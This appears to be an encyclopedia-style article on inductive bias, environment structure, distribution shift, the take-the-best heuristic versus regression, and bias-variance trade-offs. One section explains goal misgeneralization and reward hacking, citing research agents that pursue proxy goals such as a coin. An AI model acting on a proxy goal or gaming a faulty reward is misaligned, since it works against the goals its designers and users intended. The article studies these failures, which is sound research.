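# Mismatch between a trained model's inductive biases and its deployment world

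## Inductive bias, environment structure and the move from training to deployment

Developers build a machine-learning model by setting up a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and running a training algorithm that changes the weights until the program does well on a set of examples. They then deploy the model, meaning they use it on cases outside the training set. A spam filter, for instance, has to sort emails written after its training ended. The training examples alone cannot determine how the filter should treat those emails, because many rules fit the same examples but classify new emails differently.

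Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive more readily at one generalization than at others that fit the data equally well. The term does not imply a flaw. A bias helps where the world has the structure it assumes and misleads where that structure is missing.

Researchers use the term "environment structure" for the statistical features of a task world that determine which strategies succeed in it. These include how noisy the cues are, how they correlate and how fast they change. A cue is a feature that a learner uses to infer or find something it does not observe directly, as a sailor uses dark clouds to infer a coming storm. A model's inductive bias may suit the environment in which developers train it but not the one in which people use it.

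### Why every learner needs a bias

Data alone do not determine a generalization, as a small example shows. There are four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each has a correct label of either 0 or 1. A learner is told that the label of 00 is 0 and the label of 01 is 1, and must then label 10 and 11. There are four ways to label them, and each follows from a rule that fits both examples.

| Rule that fits the two seen inputs | Label of 10 | Label of 11 | Score of a learner that answers 0 for 10 and 1 for 11 |
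|---|---|---|---|
| The label is 1 only for 01 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The label copies the second digit | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The label is 1 if the digits differ | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The label is 1 if either digit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The learner in the last column assumes that only the second digit counts. It averages 50% over the four rows, as does every other possible learner. Each unseen input has the label 0 in two rows and 1 in the other two, so any answer is right half the time. Changing the pair of answers only changes which row gets the perfect score and which row, with the opposite labels, gets zero. Seeing more inputs does not help with the ones that remain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through a version with eight kinds of oatmeal, six of which the learner has already tasted. The two untasted kinds again leave four possibilities,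 and every learner averages 50% on them.

The general form of this result is the no-free-lunch theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) counted errors only on inputs outside the training set. He proved, loosely put, that for any two learning algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many possible target rules as B does. The result applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several methods on held-back data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert showed that, averaged over all possible targets, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the most errors.

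Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are not drawn evenly from the set of "all possible targets". They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given string of data. Almost all possible strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Of all strings of n binary digits, a share of at most 2^(1−k) can be produced by a program at least k digits shorter than the string, so at most about one string in half a million allows a saving of 20 digits or more. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks (models made of layers of simple connected units) are also biased toward simple patterns, and that this match with real data lets one kind of learner succeed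 on many unrelated tasks.

Wolpert had written that he was making no claim about how algorithms compare in practice, but he held that the burden of proof lies with the user of an algorithm. If the real spread of problems is uneven, it could favour the rival algorithm, and the user has to show that it doesn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that an even spread is also an assumption, and a drastic one, because it implies that past examples carry no information about new ones. Anyone who gives the four rows of the table equal weight has already assumed that the two seen labels give no information about the other two. They conclude that Wolpert gives no good reason to start from an even spread.

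That objection seems right, but a weaker claim still holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. So every such learner has a bias, and that bias fails in some situations. The theorem concerns whole learning problems, so it does not explain why a particular model failed after deployment. Goldblum and colleagues carefully distinguish these problems from the case of a trained model that receives inputs unlike its training data.

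### Where the biases of a trained model come from

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. The factors usually listed are the network's architecture, how developers present the data, the measure of error and the training algorithm. The paper studies a further factor, the network's initial weights.

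Architecture is the plainest source of inductive bias. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. This design builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner is the same sort of thing as a cat in the right corner, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) calls this type of bias a restriction bias, because it rules out some solutions altogether, and contrasts it with a soft inductive bias, which allows every solution but ranks them.

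His running example is fitting a long polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … , to a set of points. The training algorithm minimizes the error on the points plus a penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. The penalty grows with the power j, so bends are penalized more than slopes. If the points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the algorithm picks the line because it has the lowest penalty. If the points follow a curve, the polynomial can still bend to fit them. A developer who allowed only straight lines would have imposed a restriction bias, which no amount of data could overcome. Training data can override a soft bias like the penalty, but where the data contain no evidence either way, the bias alone determines the outcome.

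Data from earlier stages of training can be a source of inductive bias, even though the definition refers to "factors other than the data". Developers commonly train a large model on general material (pretraining) and then on a narrower task (fine-tuning). During fine-tuning, everything the weights retain from pretraining is a factor other than the data at hand. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect exactly for a very simple class of networks. Among all solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training ends at the one with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on each input feature depends on the weight that feature received in pretraining, and features that mattered then are penalized less. The strength of the effect varies with the scale of the initial weights, and for some choices of scale, pretraining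 doesn't affect the final solution.

A model has built-in biases by design, before it sees any data, and learned biases, which it picks up from data and carries into new situations. The difference matters when the model moves to deployment. A built-in bias reflects assumptions about the world that the designers can often state. A learned bias reflects the environment in which the model happened to learn, including regularities that nobody noticed.

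### Strategies and the environments that suit them

Researchers studied how well human decision strategies fit their environments long before modern neural networks. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can explain how scissors cut by looking at one blade. Later psychologists built a research programme on this idea and called it ecological rationality. The term refers both to the view that a strategy is good or bad relative to the environment in which someone uses it, and to the study of which strategies fit which environments. By contrast, researchers in an older tradition judged all decisions by the rules of logic and probability, whatever the setting. Because they applied the same rules everywhere, the question of where those rules work did not arise.

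*Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) divides the study of heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information, into describing the heuristics people use and identifying the environment structures in which each one succeeds or fails. For example, someone using the recognition heuristic to judge which of two cities is larger picks the only one they have heard of. This works because people talk more about large cities than small ones, but it fails for Chernobyl, which is famous for reasons unrelated to its size.

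To predict which heuristics will suit an environment, researchers need to measure it. Todd and Gigerenzer listed several measures: a cue's validity (how often it points to the right answer), its discrimination rate (how often it tells the options apart), and the redundancy among cues (how much they repeat one another). Researchers can use these to predict, for example, where take-the-best, a rule that decides on a single cue, should do well. Todd and Gigerenzer also conceded that the vocabulary for describing environments was still "woefully incomplete", and that the field lacked a deeper account of why certain structures suit certain heuristics.

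Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a similar position from learning theory. They observe that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user selects for the problem. That selection is the bias, and the algorithm can be justified only relative to it. A heuristic's bias is especially easy to identify because anyone can see the assumption in the rule. Todd and Gigerenzer note that few people rely on recognition when they know why they have heard of Chernobyl, but a model with fixed weights can set a bad rule aside in this way only if it happened to learn in training to check whether the rule applies.

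### How a deployment world can differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Situations unlike those in training are called out-of-distribution. These terms cover several different kinds of change, which a household example helps distinguish. Suppose a family trains its dog to bring the newspaper to the kitchen by giving it a treat each time it does. During the months of training, the newspaper always lies on the doormat, and nothing else ever does.

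The mildest change brings new inputs. The family switches to a newspaper with a larger format, or snow covers the porch. The dog faces unfamiliar scenes, but the right response to any given scene has not changed. In statistical notation, the distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed, while the relation between an input and its correct answer, p(y|x), has stayed the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists this case under its usual name, covariate shift, in a 2021 table of such changes. A learner can still respond correctly if its bias extends the old relation correctly to the new inputs.

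The relation between inputs and correct responses can also change. The family now reads the news on a screen and wants the dog to bring the letters and leave the paper. The same scene calls for a different response, so p(y|x) has changed, which is called concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the right answers are. A model needs new data to learn the changed relation, just as the dog needs new treats to learn what the family now wants.

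Finally, cues that always occurred together in training can stop doing so in deployment. Suppose the newspaper was always the thing on the doormat, but one morning it lands in the flower bed and a parcel sits on the doormat instead. "Newspaper" and "thing on the doormat" now refer to different objects. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls this spurious correlation, meaning that two attributes are correlated in the training data but independent at test time.

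The boundaries between types of shift depend partly on how the input is described. If the input is the whole scene, the dog should still bring the newspaper, and only the scene is new. If the input is just the object on the mat, that cue no longer indicates the right answer, which looks like concept shift. *GeSS* (2023), a collection of tests for scientific data, reserves "concept shift" for a changed causal relation, and notes that other researchers apply it to a changed statistical correlation. Because usage varies, it is safer to state what changed than to rely on the label.

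### Proxy goals and goal misgeneralization

"Bring the newspaper" and "bring whatever is on the doormat" earned the dog the same number of treats, so the treats did not determine which rule it should learn. This is underspecification, where the training data and objective leave several different solutions equally good. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, stress that the usual test of a model does not expose the problem, because developers check the model on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, where the different solutions still agree.

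D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the best possible training score requires the unreliable cue. Suppose the dog cannot see what it is picking up on dark mornings. The doormat is then its best guide, and ignoring the mat would earn it fewer treats. Two learners with the same training should show the same defect under a structural failure, but they may differ under underspecification, because an arbitrary detail such as the random starting weights can change the outcome. The remedies also differ, because an underspecified learner could have found the intended solution without lowering its training score, whereas a structural conflict makes that solution score worse.

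When the learner is a system that acts, the rival solutions can be goals. The intended goal, which some papers call the true goal, is the one the designers meant the system to pursue. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but for different behaviour in some other situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts situations, which it calls levels, by whether they reveal the difference. In a non-distinguishing level, every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, so reward there can never discourage the proxy. In a distinguishing level, the two goals call for different behaviour. The morning with the parcel is a distinguishing level, and the dog's training contained none.

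The type of failure depends on what the dog does that morning. If it trots past the flower bed, picks up the parcel and lays it neatly by the kitchen table, the failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills out-of-distribution but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. If the parcel so confuses the dog that it runs in circles and brings nothing, the failure is a capability failure, in which the system no longer acts competently toward any goal. The family rewarded the dog correctly, giving treats only for newspapers. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, in which a system does well on a faulty reward but badly by the standard the designers cared about.

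Langosco, Koch and colleagues are one of two groups of researchers who turned the idea into a definition that others can apply. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studies systems that learn from rewards for their actions. One of their agents ran past the coin it had learned to collect. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes in a new environment. One assumes an agent that acts to obtain some reward or other, and the other assumes a device that follows a routine without optimizing anything. The explanations assign the path probabilities p_agent(τ) and p_device(τ), respectively. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns low reward and, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). The definition is only partly formal because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, it does not specify how low the reward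 must be.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it perform well, while its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. Suppose a fence surrounds the flower bed and the dog has no means of getting over it. If the dog then fetches the parcel, it still satisfies the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. Both definitions are based on behaviour, so neither requires that the system hold a goal internally, and more than one goal may fit the same behaviour.

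Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. They think any complex task easily meets both, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm favour the proxy. They expect learners to end up with proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal or that give more frequent reward. The doormat is the simpler feature for the dog, because it never moves and the dog need not tell newsprint from cardboard. But simplicity depends on the learner. A dog with a good nose might find the smell of ink easier to learn than a place on the floor, and the same treats would then have taught it to fetch the newspaper.

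## Take-the-best against regression and neural networks

The fit between a bias and an environment is easiest to study when the learner is a rule short enough to write down. Take-the-best is such a rule, and since the 1990s psychologists have compared it with regression, neural networks and other methods that use far more information. In each comparison, the training and test cases come from the same environment, so there is no distribution shift. But the environment and the amount of training data vary between comparisons, and the best-performing method can change with either.

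### Two rules that ignore information

The task is to judge which of two objects scores higher on some quantity, called the criterion. In the best-known example the objects are German cities and the criterion is population. The judge knows a few yes-or-no cues about each city, such as whether it is a state capital or has a football team in the top league. A cue takes the value 1 where the answer points to a larger city and 0 where it does not. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe take-the-best as three rules:

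1. Search: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that it is 1 for one object and 0 for the other.
3. Decide: infer that the object with the 1 has the higher criterion value.

The validity of cue i is a fraction worked out from past pairs:

vᵢ = (number of correct inferences using cue i) / (number of possible inferences using cue i)

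A cue allows an inference only about pairs of cities whose values for that cue differ. If the football cue differs in four of five training pairs, and the city with the team is larger in three of those four, the cue's validity is 3/4. The formula treats each cue separately, so two cues that carry almost the same information both keep their full validity.

Tallying instead simplifies by treating all cues as equally important. The judge looks at every cue, counts how many favour each object and picks the object with the higher count. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, gives each cue its own weight and adds up the weighted cues. It chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on the training data, and each weight depends on how that cue overlaps with all the others.

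Suppose the football cue has the highest validity. City A has a team but no university or trade fair (1,0,0), while city B has a university and a trade fair but no team (0,1,1). Take-the-best picks A because of the team. Tallying picks B, by two cues to one. Regression could pick either, depending on the weights.

### The contest on twenty datasets

In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and other psychologists found that equal weighting, or tallying, predicts almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton concede that the early comparisons had a flaw. The researchers fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other, but they did not put tallying through the same test.

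Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 datasets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, which of two houses sold for more and which of two mammals sleeps longer. They now cross-validated all the methods, scoring each on data held back from fitting.

Regression was the most accurate method on the data used for fitting but the least accurate on new data, where take-the-best did best on average and tallying came second. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for each of the other two methods. The average scores all lay between roughly 68% and 78% correct, so its lead was a few percentage points. When Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the theorists expected take-the-best to trail regression by 5 to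 10 points, and none expected it to lead.

Regression's problem is usually called overfitting. The weights capture accidents of the training sample along with the real pattern, and the accidents do not recur. The set-up may also have worked against regression. Parpart, Jones and Love report in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that the original simulations split every continuous measurement at its median and recorded it as 0 or 1. A house with four bedrooms and one with five got the same value if both were above the median, so regression could not use the difference. The contest therefore compared the methods on coarse cues, which removed some of the advantage regression can gain from exact quantities.

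Studies in other fields have found similar results, though, with data in their natural form. Retail managers often treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and in a 2008 test this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a purpose-built statistical model. Another study compared 14 optimizing methods for investing in several funds with the rule "1/N", which splits the money equally. The optimizing methods estimated their settings from ten years of stock data and then predicted the following month. Using 1/N requires no estimation, and neither does forecasting by repeating last week's figure. In seven investment problems, none of the 14 methods consistently earned better returns than 1/N. Among all 15 methods, 1/N ranked first on one measure of returns but fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which relates returns to risk.

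### German cities and stronger rivals

Regression can only add cues up, so a method that lets the meaning of one cue depend on another may find patterns that regression misses. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared four such methods with take-the-best. It used 83 German cities with nine cues each and described each pair of cities by nine differences, scoring each cue as 1, 0 or −1 depending on which city, if either, it favoured. Taking every pair in both orders gave 83 × 82 = 6,806 comparisons.

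The neural network had nine inputs, two hidden units and one output. A nearest-neighbour method gave the answer from the training pair with the most similar differences. A related method from psychology, the generalized context model, used all the training pairs and gave similar ones more weight. The last method, C4.5, built a decision tree by splitting the pairs on the most informative cue and then splitting each group again on another.

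Take-the-best matched or beat all four other methods when training covered up to about 40% of the examples. With more training data, the others did slightly better. Chater and colleagues called take-the-best's performance impressive, but argued that because such different methods scored so alike, the city task was a poor way to tell them apart, and the scores gave no strong reason to think that people use take-the-best. They also did not accept that using few cues counts in its favour, because a brain that handles many pieces of information in parallel may combine nine cues as quickly as it retrieves one.

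Chater and colleagues scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including those it had trained on. This weakness mattered most where take-the-best fell behind. A method trained on 80% of the comparisons had already been given the answers to 80% of the test, which favours any method that can store particular cases. Henry Brighton, a cognitive scientist, reran the test in 2006 with proper cross-validation. Take-the-best predicted better than every rival at every sample size, and an analysis of 20 datasets showed that this was the usual pattern.

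It is less clear how far this result extends to neural networks. Gigerenzer and Brighton's plotted comparison includes a linear perceptron, which has no hidden layer and amounts to a form of regression, but no three-layer network. The evidence against the other rivals is broader. Brighton and Gigerenzer's *Homo heuristicus and the Bias* shows results for four environments: city populations, house prices, mammal lifespans and species diversity on the Galápagos islands. In all four, take-the-best beat nearest neighbour and two tree-building algorithms at most sample sizes.

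Brighton's reanalysis also suggested why take-the-best did better. He included a "greedy" version that differs only in how it orders the cues. After choosing the most valid cue, it sets aside the pairs that this cue settles and recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs. It repeats this at every step, and so takes account of how the cues depend on one another. Doing so lowered its accuracy to about the level of the machine-learning methods. The cues in the city data are correlated, some at 0.54, so take-the-best did better by ignoring a real dependence.

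### Environments that favour take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Brighton list three environment structures that favour take-the-best. One is a set of noncompensatory weights. Suppose that the criterion really is a weighted sum of cues, and that the weights have the same order as the validities. The weights are noncompensatory if each is at least as large as the sum of all the later ones:

wᵢ ≥ wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₘ

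Take-the-best and the weighted sum then give the same answer, apart from ties. The two cities from the earlier example show why.

| Weights | Sum for A = (1,0,0) | Sum for B = (0,1,1) | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | A | A |
| 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | B | A |

When three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the two lesser cues cannot outweigh the first even when they agree, so a judge who stops after the first cue loses no accuracy. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two lesser cues together can outweigh the first, and take-the-best chooses wrongly when they do. No amount of training would correct this error, because the stopping rule prevents two cues from overruling one.

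The odds condition reaches a similar result through probability. It applies where the cues are conditionally independent, meaning roughly that the errors of one cue are unrelated to the errors of another. The odds of a cue are oᵢ = vᵢ / (1 − vᵢ), so a cue that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The condition requires, for every cue, that

log oᵢ > log oᵢ₊₁ + log oᵢ₊₂ + … + log oₘ

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, which is how independent evidence combines. Take-the-best is optimal where the condition holds. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give odds of 9, 2.33 and 1.5. The two weaker cues multiply to 3.5, which is less than 9, so the condition holds. Validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 give odds of 4, 3 and 2.33. Here the weaker cues multiply to 7, so the condition fails, and when both contradict the best cue, the odds are 7 to 4 that the best cue is wrong.

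Take-the-best also benefits when cues are highly correlated, because the next cue will probably repeat what the judge has already learned, so little is lost by stopping. The evidence comes from simulations and from experiments with people. In 2007, Dieckmann and Rieskamp compared take-the-best with a rule that continues until two cues favour the same object. When cues were highly redundant, take-the-best predicted new cases at least as well as the other rule. The results on weights and odds, by contrast, are proofs about how well take-the-best can reproduce the true pattern once the cue order is right.

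Einhorn and Hogarth concluded in 1975 that tallying does well when the criterion is hard to predict, when there are at most ten objects per cue and when the cues are correlated. Hogarth and Karelaia later recommended it where cues differ little in validity and have low redundancy. The two recommendations seem to conflict on redundancy, probably because they compare tallying with different methods. Correlated cues help tallying against regression by making regression weights hard to estimate, but they also help take-the-best.

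People seem to adjust their rules to such structures, at least in part. In experiments by Bröder and by Rieskamp and Otto, participants turned to take-the-best where cue weights varied widely. Rüdiger Pohl tested the recognition heuristic with Swiss cities in 2006. Having heard of a city is a good guide to its population (validity 0.86) but barely better than chance for judging its distance from Interlaken (0.51). When judging population, 89% of participants relied on recognition, and 54% still did when judging distance.

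### Bias, variance and noise

Overfitting is only a label for what happened to regression. Statisticians explain it by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Let h be the true value and f the prediction that a method gives after training on one random sample. Different samples lead to different predictions, and f̄ is their average. The error f − h is then the sum of two steps, (f − f̄) and (f̄ − h). Squaring this sum and averaging over all samples leaves

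average of (f − h)² = (f̄ − h)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average cancel. The first term on the right is the squared bias, where bias is how far the method's predictions are off on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions depend on the particular sample. If the observations used to check the predictions contain random errors, those errors add a noise term that no method can remove.

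Suppose the true temperature tomorrow is 20 degrees, and two forecasting methods are each trained on one of three equally likely samples. Depending on the sample, Method A predicts 14, 20 or 26. Its average prediction is 20, so it has no bias, but its variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. Method B predicts 22, 23 or 24, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is about 0.7. Although Method B never predicts exactly 20, its expected squared error is about 9.7, much lower than Method A's 24.

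Bias in this formula has a narrower meaning than inductive bias. It is the average error that remains in a particular environment, so the same method can have a large bias in one environment and none in another. Inductive bias is a property of the learner, and even a strong one causes no statistical bias where its assumption holds.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of London's daily temperatures in 2000. Higher-degree polynomials fit the sampled days more closely, but degree 4 predicted the other days best. In a second test, they chose a degree-3 polynomial as the true curve. A degree-2 polynomial is too simple to match that curve and a degree-10 polynomial can match it exactly, but when both were fitted to samples of 30 noisy days, degree 2 had the smaller prediction error.

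The amount of data can reverse such a ranking. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, compared two methods of locating a Baltimore County burglar's home from the places of 15 burglaries. One method averages the crime locations. A more elaborate one calculates a probability for every spot on the map, using the finding that offenders strike less often farther from home. With all 15 burglaries, the elaborate method found the home almost exactly, while the average missed by about 1.5 kilometres. With fewer than nine, the average was closer because, although biased at every sample size, it varied much less from sample to sample. This is a single offender, chosen to illustrate the point, and the number of burglaries needed for the elaborate method to become more accurate could differ for another.

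### Two artificial environments

To find out which part of the error determines which method wins, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two environments in which they knew the true pattern and compared take-the-best with its greedy version. In a binary environment, each object's cue values, read as a binary number, give its criterion value. In a Guttman environment, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman's attitude scale, each object has all the 1s of the object below it and one more. The table gives a small version of each.

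| Criterion value | Cues in a binary environment | Cues in a Guttman environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 | |
| 6 | 1 1 0 | |
| 7 | 1 1 1 | |

The binary environment has uncorrelated cues with weights of 4, 2 and 1. These weights are noncompensatory, so take-the-best agrees with the true weighted sum. In the Guttman environment, the cues are highly correlated, and any cue that discriminates between two objects gives the correct answer. The simulations used larger versions, with 6 cues and 64 objects for the binary environment and 32 cues and 32 objects for the Guttman environment.

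Take-the-best beat the greedy version in the Guttman environment and lost to it in the binary one. It was unbiased in both, and almost all of the difference in error came from variance.

A count over the pairs shows how this can happen in the binary environment. The first cue is always right because it decides the leading digit. The second is right in only 75% of the pairs on which it discriminates, since the first cue often outweighs it, and the third in 62.5%. In general, the validity of cue i is 1/2 + 1/2ⁱ, which puts the fifth and sixth cues at about 53% and 52%. Two cues this close can't be ordered reliably from a small sample, so take-the-best ends up with a different order each time. The greedy version first removes the pairs that the earlier cues settle. The next cue is always right among the remaining pairs, which is much easier to detect.

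In the Guttman environment, the same step wastes data. Suppose the sample contains only the objects with values 0 and 4 in the table. They differ on four cues, and the object with the higher value has a 1 on each, so take-the-best has evidence about all four. The greedy version uses up this one pair on the first cue it picks and has no data left to learn about the other three. It needs the third cue to tell the objects with values 1 and 2 apart.

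The result suggests that a noncompensatory pattern is not enough for take-the-best to do well. The pattern guarantees that the rule can represent the truth, but when data are scarce, performance depends on how reliably a method finds the right cue order, which is hard in the binary environment. Redundancy among cues is a better sign that take-the-best will do well, because a learner can then learn several things from the same pair. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that ignoring the dependencies between cues can lower variance, and that this tends to help when samples are small and observations are noisy. They add that natural environments often meet these conditions.

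### Heuristics as extreme priors

Chater and colleagues had argued that the success of a heuristic needs an explanation in terms of rational norms such as probability theory. In 2018 Parpart and colleagues gave such an explanation and used it to argue against the idea that less information can be better. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a spread of beliefs about the unknown weights, and revises it with data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to shift it. Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, reached as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

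The proof for tallying starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y holds the outcomes of the training pairs and X their cue values. The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second penalizes large weights. The penalty has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior on each weight, centred on zero with variance η², where θ equals the noise variance divided by η². Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the direction of each cue, so they keep only the half of the prior on that side of zero. As η shrinks toward zero, each weight approaches η√(2/π), or about 0.8η, whatever the data. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which of two objects scores higher, so the learner in effect weights the cues equally, as tallying does.

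Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that penalizes dependencies between cues. The model has one copy of the outcome for each cue, and the prior penalizes only the weights that link a copy to the other cues. Every copy gives the ordinary regression answer when there is no penalty, but when the penalty is infinite, each copy depends only on its own cue. The weight of that cue is then 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so a validity of 0.75 gives a weight of 0.5. If the learner follows the copy with the strongest signal, it decides by the most valid cue that discriminates between the options.

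Both constructions place a heuristic at one end of a scale and regression at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested models along the whole scale on 20 datasets that had been used to argue for heuristics. For the tallying scale, they trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and repeated each test 1,000 times. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 datasets at every sample size. Intermediate strengths also predicted best on the scale that ends in take-the-best. Models with these intermediate priors use all the data but give them less influence than regression does. Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never optimal if the learner can combine it with the right prior.

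A side result shows that regression had done worse than the heuristics because it got the direction of some cues wrong. In the tallying experiment, the regression end of the scale did better than tallying. Parpart and colleagues explain that every model there received the direction of each cue in advance, so regression could not make its typical small-sample mistake of giving a helpful cue a negative weight. Those directions came from the full dataset, including the test pairs, so the models had information that a learner in a new environment would lack. When the methods had to learn the directions from the training data, the heuristics regained their advantage over regression.

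Parpart and colleagues also found that the advantage of take-the-best depends on the amount of training data. In the house-price dataset, with 22 houses and 10 cues, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training pairs and lost to it after 100. Brighton had found take-the-best ahead at most sample sizes on house prices, but he compared it with other methods. He also varied the number of objects in training, while Parpart and colleagues divided the pairs at random, so the same house could appear in both training and test pairs. That may make the test easier for a flexible method.

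How is a learner to know the right strength for the prior? The curves show that some intermediate value beats both ends, but a learner with 20 training pairs cannot read the best value off a test set. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, offer a partial remedy. They first fit a heuristic to the training data and then penalize regression weights for departing from the heuristic's weights instead of from zero:

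‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²

If θ is too large, ridge regression shrinks every weight toward zero and its accuracy falls to chance. With the new penalty, a large θ instead makes the model behave like tallying or take-the-best, which still perform reasonably well. When trained on 50 examples from each of the 20 datasets, the models with heuristic priors performed best under the worst choice of θ.

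The objection refutes the strong form of the less-is-more claim. Gigerenzer and Brighton had written that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if those strategies took no extra effort. But the intermediate models did better than the heuristics in every dataset tested. In Wilson's terms, a heuristic is a restriction bias, and a prior of finite strength is a soft bias.

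The ecological claim still holds, and Parpart and colleagues in effect restate it. In their account, heuristics succeed because they act as strong priors that approximate the real structure of the environment, so a heuristic used in the wrong environment acts as a strong but mistaken prior. Their guarantee of optimality also holds only for a correctly specified model. Brighton argues that in many natural and social settings nobody can write down the true process, and that the study of ecological rationality compares the prediction errors of available methods without claiming that any is optimal. This is a fair defence of the comparisons, but it doesn't support the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself, because the intermediate models are also available methods and had lower errors.

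### Does the variance argument apply to very large networks?

The network that Chater and colleagues trained had 20 connections between its units, while current language models have billions of weights. On the traditional view, models that large should predict very poorly. Brighton expresses this view about multilayer networks, writing that their many parameters bring the hope of low bias at the risk of high variance.

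In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) challenged the textbook prediction that a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model grows. They observed this fall and rise, but the error peaked near the size at which the model could just fit every training example. In larger models it fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent, and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) observed it in modern image and language networks in *Deep Double Descent*. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured bias and variance separately and found that bias fell steadily as networks grew, while variance rose to a peak and then declined.

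Linear regression shows how variance can decline. Take n training examples with p features that are independent and follow a standard bell curve, and let the noise have a variance of 1. With fewer features than examples, the noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the average prediction error. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. If training picks the set with the smallest squared weights, the contribution of the noise is n/(p − n − 1). For 50 examples the formulas give these values:

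| Number of features | 10 | 40 | 48 | 52 | 60 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 0.26 | 4.4 | 48 | 50 | 5.6 | 0.11 |

Near 50 features, the data only just determine the weights, which have to take extreme values to fit the noise. With 500 features, many solutions fit the noise, and the one with the smallest weights spreads it thinly over all the features. The model with 500 features is therefore less sensitive to noise than the one with 10.

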